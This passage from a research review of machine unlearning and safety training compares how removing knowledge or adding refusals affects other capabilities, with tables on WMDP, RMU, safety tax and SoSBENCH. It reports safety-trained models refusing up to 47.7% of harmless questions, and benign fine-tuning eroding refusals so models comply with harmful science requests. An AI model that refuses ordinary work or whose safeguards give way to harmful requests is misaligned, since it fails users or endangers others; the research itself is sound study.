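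The failure rates do not distinguish between levels of the hierarchy, and the examples of edits spreading too far involve neighbouring facts, neither more general than the other. Changing the year for DNA also changed the year for RNA, and changing the date of the Declaration of Independence also changed the date of the Constitution.

### What the results for each level show

The paper's introduction says over-spreading is worst at higher levels, but its results section says it is worst at lower ones. An appendix adds that changes at the root spread downward more strongly than changes at the leaves spread upward, but no published numbers support this. The tables there give only the accuracy at each level, not how changing one level affects another.

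Luo and colleagues also report that changes at the root have a lower maximum accuracy than changes at the leaves, which can reach near-perfect accuracy. AlphaEdit's scores do not support this. With 10,000 examples, its average across all models and subjects was about 27% at the root, 28% at the intermediate level and 25% at the leaves, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores move in steps of 4.17 points, which implies tests of 24 questions, so a score of 25% has a standard error of about 9 points.

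An older editor, MEND, did better at the leaves, averaging 35% with 10,000 examples, compared with 18% at the root and 17% at the intermediate level. With a single example, the leaves had scored 34% and the root 29%, so most of the gap appeared because extra training lowered the root score. Leaf facts may be easier to edit with MEND, but these scores show how facts respond when they are the target of an edit, not how damage spreads to other facts. With unlearning by gradient ascent, the root and the leaves both averaged 15.6%.

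Scores on unrelated MMLU subjects, which give some indirect evidence about collateral damage, do not favour the hypothesis. AlphaEdit sometimes cut the MMLU scores of the three smaller Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to between 23% and 27%, which is close to guessing. With 1,000 or more examples, this happened in 5 of 12 model-subject combinations after root edits, 7 after intermediate edits and 9 after leaf edits. Changing specific facts was at least as destructive as changing broad ones. But a collapse across unrelated subjects looks more like the general breakdown that long runs of edits can cause than like damage that follows a hierarchy.

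The other models' results add little. The largest Llama model and most of the Qwen models kept their MMLU scores at every level. For the Mistral and Gemma models, the published editing and unlearning scores are almost identical cell by cell, which suggests that one set was copied into the other by mistake.

### Leaving a skill out of training

A clearer asymmetry appears in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided reasoning over long texts into simpler skills and generated training examples for each. They hid labelled questions in long documents of unrelated text. To test logic, they asked the model to answer the question with a given label in whichever document also contained two other given labels. To test calculation, they asked it to find several hidden questions, solve them and combine the answers, for example by adding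 them.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples. Its logic score rose from about 18% to 68.8%, and its calculation score from 42.1% to 80.7%. When they repeated the training without the logic examples, the calculation score was 12.3 points lower than after full training. Without the calculation examples, the logic score was 6.0 points lower. They conclude that calculation over long texts relies on logical structure, which fits the hypothesis.

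The asymmetry is larger when the losses are measured as a share of what the model gained from training. Calculation lost about 32% of its gain, while logic lost about 12%. The two interventions removed the same amount of data, since logic and calculation each made up two fifteenths of the training mix.

Leaving out equal amounts of data does not necessarily harm each target skill equally, however. Leaving out the logic examples lowered the logic score by 29 points and the calculation score by 42% as much. The ratio would be the same in the other direction if leaving out the calculation examples lowered the calculation score by about 14 points. The calculation score may also be easy to lower. Leaving out the examples that scatter one problem across several documents lowered it by 10.5 points, almost as much as leaving out the logic examples did.

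Those scattered problems could be a more general foundation than logic. When they were left out of training, every other skill scored lower, and the model did worse on two standard long-text benchmarks than it had before any of this training. Training without them therefore damaged abilities the model already had, whereas the calculation score without logic examples may only reflect a smaller gain.

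The study compares models trained without certain examples, much like the retrained models that unlearning research treats as the ideal. It therefore shows how much learning to calculate depends on logic data. A model that has already learned both skills may no longer need the logic examples, and removing its logic ability could harm calculation by more or less than 12.3 points.

### Skills that models tend to master together

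Another approach is to look for dependence between skills across many existing models. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 3,811 models to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the skills each question requires and grouped the labels into 100 skills. They then used a statistical model to estimate how well each language model had mastered each skill. In the dependence analysis, a language model counts as having mastered a skill if its predicted average score on that skill's questions exceeds 50%.

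Many pairs of skills show a one-way pattern. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 (95%) had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. Of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules, only those 52 (31%) had also mastered dice rolls. Arda and colleagues draw a link from the more common skill to the rarer one when the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points and the skills are strongly associated (an odds ratio above 10). After they removed most of the redundant links, 304 remained, connecting 86 of the skills.

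The association is much stronger than chance would produce. Before removing redundant links, the researchers found 1,031, compared with at most 51 when they shuffled each skill's mastery labels across the models. But the direction of a link is weak evidence that one skill depends on the other. Both shares have the same number of models in the numerator, so the link always runs from the skill that more models have mastered to the one that fewer have. Two skills that do not depend on each other would produce the same pattern if both improved with general ability and one had harder questions. For example, solving problems about dice rolls does not obviously require knowing when a factorial is divisible by a given number.

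Individual links are also unstable. Only 29 direct links appeared at all three mastery thresholds that Arda and colleagues tried (40%, 50% and 60%). Pairs of model families shared only 9% to 31% of the links found in either family.

The same data could support a somewhat better test, because they include 81 base models paired with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning significantly raised the estimated mastery of 11 skills and lowered that of three. If rarer skills depend on the common skills linked to them, the rarer skills should tend to fall when the common ones do, more often than common skills fall when rarer ones do. Arda and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they note that establishing dependence would require intervening on particular skills, for example through fine-tuning.

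### The missing experiment

None of these studies removes a general skill and one that depends on it, at equal strength, from the same trained model. Siboni and Rostami's finding that definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but not the reverse, somewhat supports the hypothesis. But a general skill can help a model learn a specific one even if the specific skill doesn't depend on it afterwards.

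Researchers could run a direct test by removing subtraction from one copy of a model and long division from another, at equal strength, and then measuring the other skill in each copy. A third copy with random noise added would serve as a control.

If removing subtraction harmed long division more, the researchers could supply the model with the result of each subtraction as it worked. If its long division recovered, the model would still have the procedure and lack only the subtraction step. If long division stayed poor, the intervention would probably have damaged the procedure itself. A better unlearning method might avoid damaging the procedure, but no method can remove subtraction and keep a skill that uses it at every step.

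## Does overlap between representations cause the damage?

Overlap between representations helps explain which capabilities suffer when a model unlearns something, and one controlled experiment suggests that overlap causes part of the damage. But overlap is mutual, so it does little to predict which of two capabilities will harm the other more.

### The Entanglement Score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured overlap in image classifiers. For a forget set $S$ and a retain set $R$, their Entanglement Score is

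$$\text{ES}=\frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac12\big(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\big)}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the network's representation of example $i$ just before the final layer, and $\mu_R$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu$ are the average representations of the retain set, the forget set and all the data. The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. In one dimension, two equally large sets that each have a variance of 1 score 2 if their centres are 2 apart and 8 if their centres are 1 apart.

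To vary the score, the researchers ranked the training images by their distance from the overall centre and took sets of 3,000 neighbouring images from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this gave forget sets with average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that train the network on wrong labels did especially badly, probably because a network that learns a new label for a forgotten image tends to give the same label to retained images with nearly the same representation.

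This evidence is only correlational. The forget sets contained different images, so some sets could be harder to unlearn for reasons other than overlap. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that images the network had memorised were harder to unlearn with most methods. Their measure of success also combines accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, so a poor score can result from incomplete forgetting, collateral damage or both.

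Language models show a similar pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning changed a model's answers more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in representation space. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in the probability of the correct answer between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. Both measure similarity using the model's own representations, whereas Shah and colleagues measured entanglement using a graph of names. But similar facts may also differ from dissimilar ones in other ways, and in ordinary fine-tuning similarity barely predicts what a model forgets.

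### Selective Gradient Masking

A stronger test would change the overlap inside the model and keep the data and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul and colleagues did this with Selective Gradient Masking, a training technique that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed to confine a subject to a small part of a network. In the biology experiments, each layer reserves one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training then treats three groups of articles differently:

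- For articles labelled as biology, the whole network predicts the text, but training sets the gradients of the ordinary weights to zero. Only the biology weights change.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, training switches the biology weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, training updates the whole network as usual.

The last group inevitably contains some biology, for example in articles about medicine. But once the biology weights have specialised, unlabelled biology text mostly updates those weights too, an effect known as absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They deleted the Spanish weights and found that the rest of the model had learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would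 learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% as many.

The technique is designed for removing knowledge, which requires only setting the reserved weights to zero after training. A model that lost its biology knowledge this way needed 350 steps of further training to recover it, compared with 50 after RMU. The technique required 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

Even perfect removal would have reduced performance in adjacent subjects. A model trained without any of the articles labelled as biology was worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than one trained on everything.

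Separating knowledge after pretraining is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a trained model. With gradient masking alone, the model still answered 68.4% of questions correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after the researchers removed those parts. Gradient masking controls where new knowledge goes but does not remove what the other weights already hold.

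### Separating biology from everything else

Wybitul and colleagues used masking only to control the overlap, and left the biology weights in place. They trained six models, applying masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They then made each model unlearn biology with the three methods described earlier, none of which used information about how the models had been trained.

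More masking separated the representations of biology from those of the retain set, as measured by the Entanglement Score and two other distance measures. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models are closer to two groups than to a smooth scale. The table compares the model without masking to the most separated models at the point where each had lost the same amount of ability in biology.

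| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set without masking | Damage to the adjacent set without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large | About 4 times as large |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as large | Larger, but error ranges overlap |

*Damage in the most entangled model relative to the most separated ones, from Wybitul and colleagues. The error ranges also overlap for the retain set under weight divergence regularisation.*

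The data and unlearning methods were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models. This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between similar facts. The evidence is clearest for gradient ascent, where separation reduced the damage even to adjacent subjects. For RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, although its representations still overlapped heavily. RMU also did so little damage that differences on the adjacent set would be hard to detect.

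Besides changing the overlap between representations, masking concentrates knowledge of biology in a few weights, so gradient ascent on biology text would mostly change those weights. That alone might protect other subjects, even if their representations still overlapped with those of biology. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement broadly enough to include shared weights, and acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too. The experiment therefore supports shared structure as a cause of damage, but does not show how much of the effect comes from shared representations.

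The models are also tiny by current standards, and the researchers only ever removed biology, so the experiment does not test for directional asymmetry.

### Why close neighbours suffer most

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out exactly how damage grows with similarity in a simple case. A linear model predicts the dot product $x\cdot\theta$ for each example $x$ and learns from targets with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. To delete one example, $x_f$, the researchers take $T$ steps of gradient ascent on its squared error.

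Each step multiplies the model's error on $x_f$ by $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$. It also shifts the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ in proportion to $x_q\cdot x_f$. Compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, the expected squared error on $x_q$ rises by

$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2,$$

plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of training examples grows. The dot product appears squared because the model's errors on the two examples are almost uncorrelated. A shift in the prediction for $x_q$ is then as likely to start in the wrong direction as in the right one, and on average only the square of the shift remains. A retained example with half the dot product suffers a quarter of the damage.

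Swapping the deleted and retained examples leaves the dot product unchanged, so any asymmetry must come from the last factor. The deleted example affects that factor only through its length. If two examples have equal length, deleting either one therefore damages the other by the same amount, however similar they are.

Suppose instead that one example has length 2, the other has length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, so their dot product is 1. With $\eta=0.05$, a single step of deleting either example raises the error on the other by the same amount. After five steps, deleting the longer example raises the error on the shorter one by $1.20\,\sigma^2$, while deleting the shorter one raises the error on the longer one by $0.37\,\sigma^2$.

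But those five steps multiply the model's error on the longer example by 5.4 and its error on the shorter one by only 1.6. If each deletion is instead tuned to double the error on its own target, the asymmetry reverses. Deleting the longer example then raises the error on the shorter one by $0.06\,\sigma^2$, while deleting the shorter one raises the error on the longer one by $1\,\sigma^2$, 16 times as much. The direction of the asymmetry therefore depends on whether the comparison matches the deletions by number of steps or by effect on their own targets.

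Dolgova and Stich used real images to test whether unlearning does more damage to similar classes. When a network unlearned the digit 9 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on the digits closest to 9 in representation space. They then deleted half of the couches from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
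|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, from Dolgova and Stich. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change without the deleted images.*

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all retained images but by 33 points on the retained couches. The network recognised the retained couches slightly less often than the ones it was supposed to forget.

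Their remedy, the local teacher, is a small network trained on the retained images nearest to the deleted ones. Its predictions replace the deleted images' labels, so the main network learns to treat a deleted couch roughly as a retrained network would. This restored most of the accuracy on retained couches but less of it on new ones, though the scores for new couches varied by 5 or 6 points between runs. Dolgova and Stich prove that such a gap is possible in a related case, where unlearning uses random labels. Training on the whole retain set can then fix the errors on every retained example and still leave errors on new examples similar to the deleted ones. Testing only on the retained training data can therefore understate the damage.

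### Removing the conflict from the gradients

If forgetting harms other knowledge because the forgetting and retain gradients conflict, a developer can try to remove the conflict before each update. One method, PCGrad, uses the gradient projection described earlier. When the gradient $g_f$ of the forgetting loss and the gradient $g_r$ of the retain loss have a negative dot product, it subtracts from $g_f$ its component along $g_r$, and then adds $g_r$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, apply this separately to each module of the network. They call the problem asymmetric because they treat retention as more important than forgetting.

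Their own method, SAGO, compares the gradients entry by entry. It uses the entry from $g_f$ where the signs agree and the entry from $g_r$ where they differ. For example, if $g_f=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(-1,-2)$, PCGrad produces $(1.8,-3.4)$, whose first entry still has the opposite sign to the retain gradient's. SAGO produces $(-1,-1)$, which has the same signs as the retain gradient in both entries.

Xiao and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using SimNPO together with training on retained text. Without PCGrad or SAGO as a correction, the MMLU score fell from 59.8% to 26.7%, close to guessing. PCGrad kept it at 56.4% and SAGO at 57.4%, so PCGrad, the older method, provided most of the benefit. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.4% to between 26% and 29% in all three cases, so weaker forgetting explains little of the difference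 in MMLU scores.

Close neighbours remained much harder to protect. Removing facts about 50 famous people from Llama 3 lowered the score on questions about neighbouring subjects from 85.1 to 44.9. PCGrad raised it to 53.5 and SAGO to 56.9, which is still only two thirds of the original score. The two tests use different scales, but the contrast fits the idea that conflict is harder to avoid where overlap is greater. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that beyond a certain level of difficulty, no single update can achieve the required forgetting without harming the retain set.

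Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, use a separate stage to handle the adjacent set, the retained data most closely related to the forget set. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on distant retained data constant, and does not try to protect the adjacent set. The second stage repairs performance on the adjacent set, using only the part of that set's gradient that should leave the other two losses unchanged.

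In this repair, plain projection holds only the average loss on the forget set constant, so the network can start to recognise some forgotten images again if its loss on others rises. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole distribution of losses. Without this penalty, accuracy on the forget set climbed back to about 19%.

They tested the method on a network that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, such as fish. They wanted the network to stop classifying aquarium fish as fish but still recognise the other four kinds. On the training images, accuracy on aquarium fish fell from nearly 100% to zero, while accuracy on the other fish stayed at 98.2%. On new images, accuracy on the other fish fell by only 1.8 points. A competing method, DELETE, also reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to zero, but left accuracy on the other fish at 3.6%. Its accuracy on the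 remaining 95 classes was 98.4%, so its average over all retained classes would still be about 94.5%.

A network retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish, so this goal goes beyond the usual ideal for unlearning. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which data are adjacent, though representations can help to find them. Xu and colleagues ranked retained examples by their distance from the forget set and trained more often on the closest ones. This raised the score on neighbouring knowledge by 9% to 10% and barely changed how much the model forgot.

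### Does overlap predict the direction?

The Entanglement Score and the other distance measures in the biology experiment are symmetric, so by themselves they cannot predict whether removing biology harms chemistry more than removing chemistry harms biology.

Weighting the overlap by curvature does not solve the problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, derive how perfect removal, meaning retraining without the forget set, changes the loss on a retained example $i$. When the forget set is small, the change is approximately

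$$\rho\; g_i^\top H^{-1} g_f,$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the forget set relative to the retain set, $g_i$ and $g_f$ are the gradients for the retained example and the forget set, and $H$ is the curvature of the retain loss. It follows that two small datasets of equal size should affect each other's loss almost equally under perfect removal. If one is three times as large, removing it should do about three times as much damage as removing the other. The approximation may fail for a subject that makes up much of the training data.

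The same study's results allow a rare comparison in both directions, though Huang and colleagues do not make it. Their vision model divides photographs of rooms into objects (segmentation), estimates depth, and estimates which way each surface faces. They removed what the model had learned about one task from 10% of the images, then tested all three tasks on the rest. With an unlearning method called NegGrad+, removing segmentation lowered the score for surface direction from 0.671 to 0.583. When they removed surface direction instead, the segmentation score went from 0.935 to 0.940.

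This gap does not obviously arise because one removal was stronger than the other, since each lowered the score on its own forget set by about 0.23. Five of the other six methods showed a gap in the same direction, and the sixth damaged both tasks equally. But removing depth also lowered the surface direction score to 0.605, a drop three quarters as large as the one from removing segmentation. Much of the gap is therefore probably because the surface direction score falls easily, whatever the model unlearns.

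Overlap is a good but incomplete explanation of which capabilities are damaged, and the evidence does not show that it explains which direction has more damage. The direction depends on differences between the two capabilities, such as how strongly the model represents each one, how much training data each has and how close its answers are to flipping. The six biology models could be used to test this. If overlap only sets the overall amount of damage, separating biology from chemistry should reduce the harm in both directions by about the same proportion, and any asymmetry should remain.

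## How do safety interventions and other capabilities affect each other?

Safety interventions often reduce a model's other capabilities only slightly on average, but the losses can be severe in subjects closely related to the hazard, and some kinds of safety training badly weaken reasoning. In the other direction, fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model answer harmful questions that it used to refuse. Researchers have not compared the two kinds of training at equal strength, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

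### Removing hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover material close to a hazard, such as its precursors or components, so that the test does not itself give away anything sensitive. Along with it came RMU, the unlearning method that Wybitul and colleagues later used to remove biology. RMU minimises

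$$\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in one chosen layer and $h_0(t)$ is its representation in the original model. The first term pushes hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, at a length set by $c$, which later layers cannot easily interpret. The second holds other text in place. Only three layers change.

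Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected text on ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar text could reteach the model what RMU was removing. The loss therefore did little to protect knowledge closely related to the hazardous material. The table gives scores for CUT, an earlier version of the method, on WMDP and on related subjects in MMLU.

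| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP, computer security | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning, from Li and colleagues. Guessing gives 25%.*

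Zephyr lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall but all its measurable ability in virology. A large loss in one subject barely changes the average because MMLU has 57 subjects. If each counted equally, a 30-point loss in one would lower the average by about half a point. The larger model also lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, a serious loss for anyone who defends networks. RMU itself produced the same pattern on Zephyr. Scores in college biology and computer science held up, while those in virology and computer security fell steeply.

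Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove whole school subjects from Zephyr. Removing law lowered the law score by 28.9 points, from 56.7% to 27.8%, and the score for jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, by 34.3 points, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics took only 4.4 points off econometrics. Removing physics took 5.4 points off mathematics, but this was more than half of its margin over guessing, because mathematics had started at 34.6%. They did not run any of these tests in reverse, for example by removing mathematics and testing physics.

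They did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities.

A model that scores low on WMDP may still give harmful answers. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 harmful requests across six sciences for *SoSBENCH* and counted how often models complied.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | All six sciences | MMLU |
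|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0 → 87.0 | 75.0 → 77.8 | 91.4 → 92.2 | 90.3 → 89.6 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2 → 57.2 | 67.0 → 65.8 | 77.4 → 80.4 | 80.6 → 77.5 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

*Harmful answers and MMLU accuracy before and after RMU, in per cent, from Jiang and colleagues.*

After RMU, Zephyr answered 31.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, not far above guessing, but it still complied with 87% of SoSBENCH's harmful biology requests. The two results can differ because SoSBENCH's judge counts any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, and RMU does not train a model to refuse.

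Jiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning may harm performance on science-intensive tasks. They cite a one-point fall on MMLU, but MMLU also covers law and history, so the virology scores are much better evidence. Almost all of the reduction in harmful answers was in biology. With 500 requests per science, the small rises and falls in the other sciences could be noise.

### What safety training costs a reasoning model

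Developers more often train a model to refuse than remove what it knows. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in *Safety Tax*. They started from s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason, and fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one with a short, fixed line of thought and one, from the SafeChain dataset, with long reasoning.

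| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or trained on SafeChain refusals | 56.3 | 30.8 |

*Per cent, from Huang and colleagues. Accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.*

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. On a competition test with 30 problems, the number it solved fell from 12 to 4. Five passes over examples with hardly any reasoning may have taught the model to stop thinking early, in which case the ability was suppressed more than erased. Huang and colleagues did not test how quickly the ability would return.

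Results on two other reasoning models varied a lot. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1.0 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers. It also reduced harmful answers by only 8.6 points. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers.

Refusal length is probably not the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability.

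Later studies found that safety training reduced other capabilities much less. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same short refusals but trained only a rank-1 LoRA update. On three DeepSeek models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, this made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their mathematics, science and coding scores stayed close to those of the original models. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the largest model's in coding, and some of the smallest model's scores rose. The safety tests used only direct questions, with no attempts to trick the model.

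Their explanation is that refusing requires a change in very few directions, while full fine-tuning changes many. They measured the stable rank of the full update, roughly the number of directions it uses, and found 40 to 100 in most layers. In a simplified linear model, they derive that

$$\text{damage}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{rank of the update beyond what the new task needs}}{\text{dimension of the capability to be preserved}}.$$

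By this formula, the same surplus does ten times as much damage to a capability with 100 dimensions as to one with 1,000. Reasoning would be well protected because it is complex, but simpler capabilities would not. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found some support for this. LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off when they gave safety training to a model whose main skill was following instructions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for instruction-tuned models and recommends LoRA as a safety patch that preserves performance. Which is right may depend on the abilities tested.

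A survey from the same year, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that remedies had reduced the tax but that a slight one remained. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report eliminating it. They use reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, harmless requests and ordinary problems in mathematics, code and other fields. SAVeR² also projects the safety gradient whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, as PCGrad does, so that, to first order, the safety update no longer harms reasoning.

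| Original model | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

*Average scores before and after training, from Sun and colleagues. General ability combines five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.*

The average loss is close to zero, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.0 points on one of the two coding tests. The projection seems to explain only part of this result. Without it, the same model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on that coding test, far smaller losses than Huang and colleagues found. Including ordinary problems in the training probably helped at least as much, since leaving them out lowered the two scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points.

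Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions, which reasoning tests don't measure. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of the harmless questions in three tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. After safety training without harmless requests, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate, and lowered the average on two safety tests from 99.0 to 96.1. Users with innocent questions about sensitive subjects would notice these refusals more than a one-point drop on a coding test.

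### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests before customers fine-tune it. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can undo some of these refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*).

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same effect in Gemma and Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Safety fell substantially in both, though less than after training on harmful examples. So the low-rank updates that protected reasoning from safety training did not protect refusals from mathematics training. This fits Xue and Mirzasoleiman's formula, in which a capability with few dimensions has little protection, but the comparison is only suggestive because their theory was not meant to cover the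 effect of mathematics training on refusals.

Huang and colleagues measured the size of the effect for reasoning training. All three of their reasoning models came from the same Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test questions.

| Reasoning model | Gain on GPQA | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | +18.2 | +43.7 |
| DeepSeek-32B | +15.2 | +34.0 |
| LIMO-32B | +9.1 | +12.8 |

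*Percentage points relative to the original Qwen model, calculated from the scores in Huang and colleagues.*

They suggest that models lose more safety the more their reasoning improves. The models' order is consistent with this, but three models trained on different data are not enough to establish it. The measure of harm is also broad (one example question asks for a Spanish swear word), so a rise of 43.7 points does not mean a similar rise in dangerous assistance.

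Specialised science models seem to have the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested six and found none safer than general-purpose models. BioMistral, a model for medicine and biology, complied with 91.5% of the harmful requests. The researchers suspect that its specialist training eroded earlier safeguards. Comparing each specialised model with the model it was trained from would show whether that is true, because some of the original models may have had few safeguards to lose.

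### Comparing the two directions

Huang and colleagues measured both effects in one training sequence, which allows a rough comparison. Reasoning training raised average accuracy on the three tests by 22.6 points and harmful answers by 43.7, or 1.9 points of safety lost per point of reasoning gained. Training on short refusals then lowered harmful answers by 59.6 points and accuracy by 30.9, or 0.5 points of reasoning lost per point of safety gained. Per point gained, reasoning training appears to damage safety almost four times as much as safety training damages reasoning.

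But a point of accuracy and a point of harmful answers are different units, and the asymmetry appears only if they are treated as equal. Both runs showed the same trade-off between reasoning and safety, about 1.9 points of harmful answers for every point of accuracy. The results fit a single trade-off just as well, with the two kinds of training moving the model in opposite directions along it.

The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in safety varies, however. SafeChain reduced harmful answers by 4.2 points for each point of accuracy lost, and the methods that lose little or no accuracy have an even better ratio. A developer can therefore choose safety data that harm reasoning less, and perhaps reasoning data that harm safety less.

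The two runs also started from different models. Reasoning training started with a model that refused fairly reliably, and safety training with one that reasoned well and refused less. For a fair test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on reasoning and one on refusals, and stop each at the same fraction of the largest gain that its training can produce. They would also need the random-noise control for fragile scores.

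For small, plain gradient steps, safety and reasoning should affect each other's losses equally, like any two capabilities. The projection in SAVeR² deliberately breaks this symmetry. It removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning but leaves the reasoning update unchanged, so training on reasoning can still harm safety. Sun and colleagues partly compensate by training on the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety gradient.

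### When removal spreads to other harmful answers

Interference can also help a safety intervention. No developer can list every harmful question in advance, so removing some harmful answers is much more useful if others disappear too. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on 100 of the requests and tested them on the other 100.

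Safe Unlearning makes harmful answers less probable with a loss similar to NPO's. Two other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep answering ordinary ones.

| Unseen harmful requests | Llama, before → after | Mistral, before → after |
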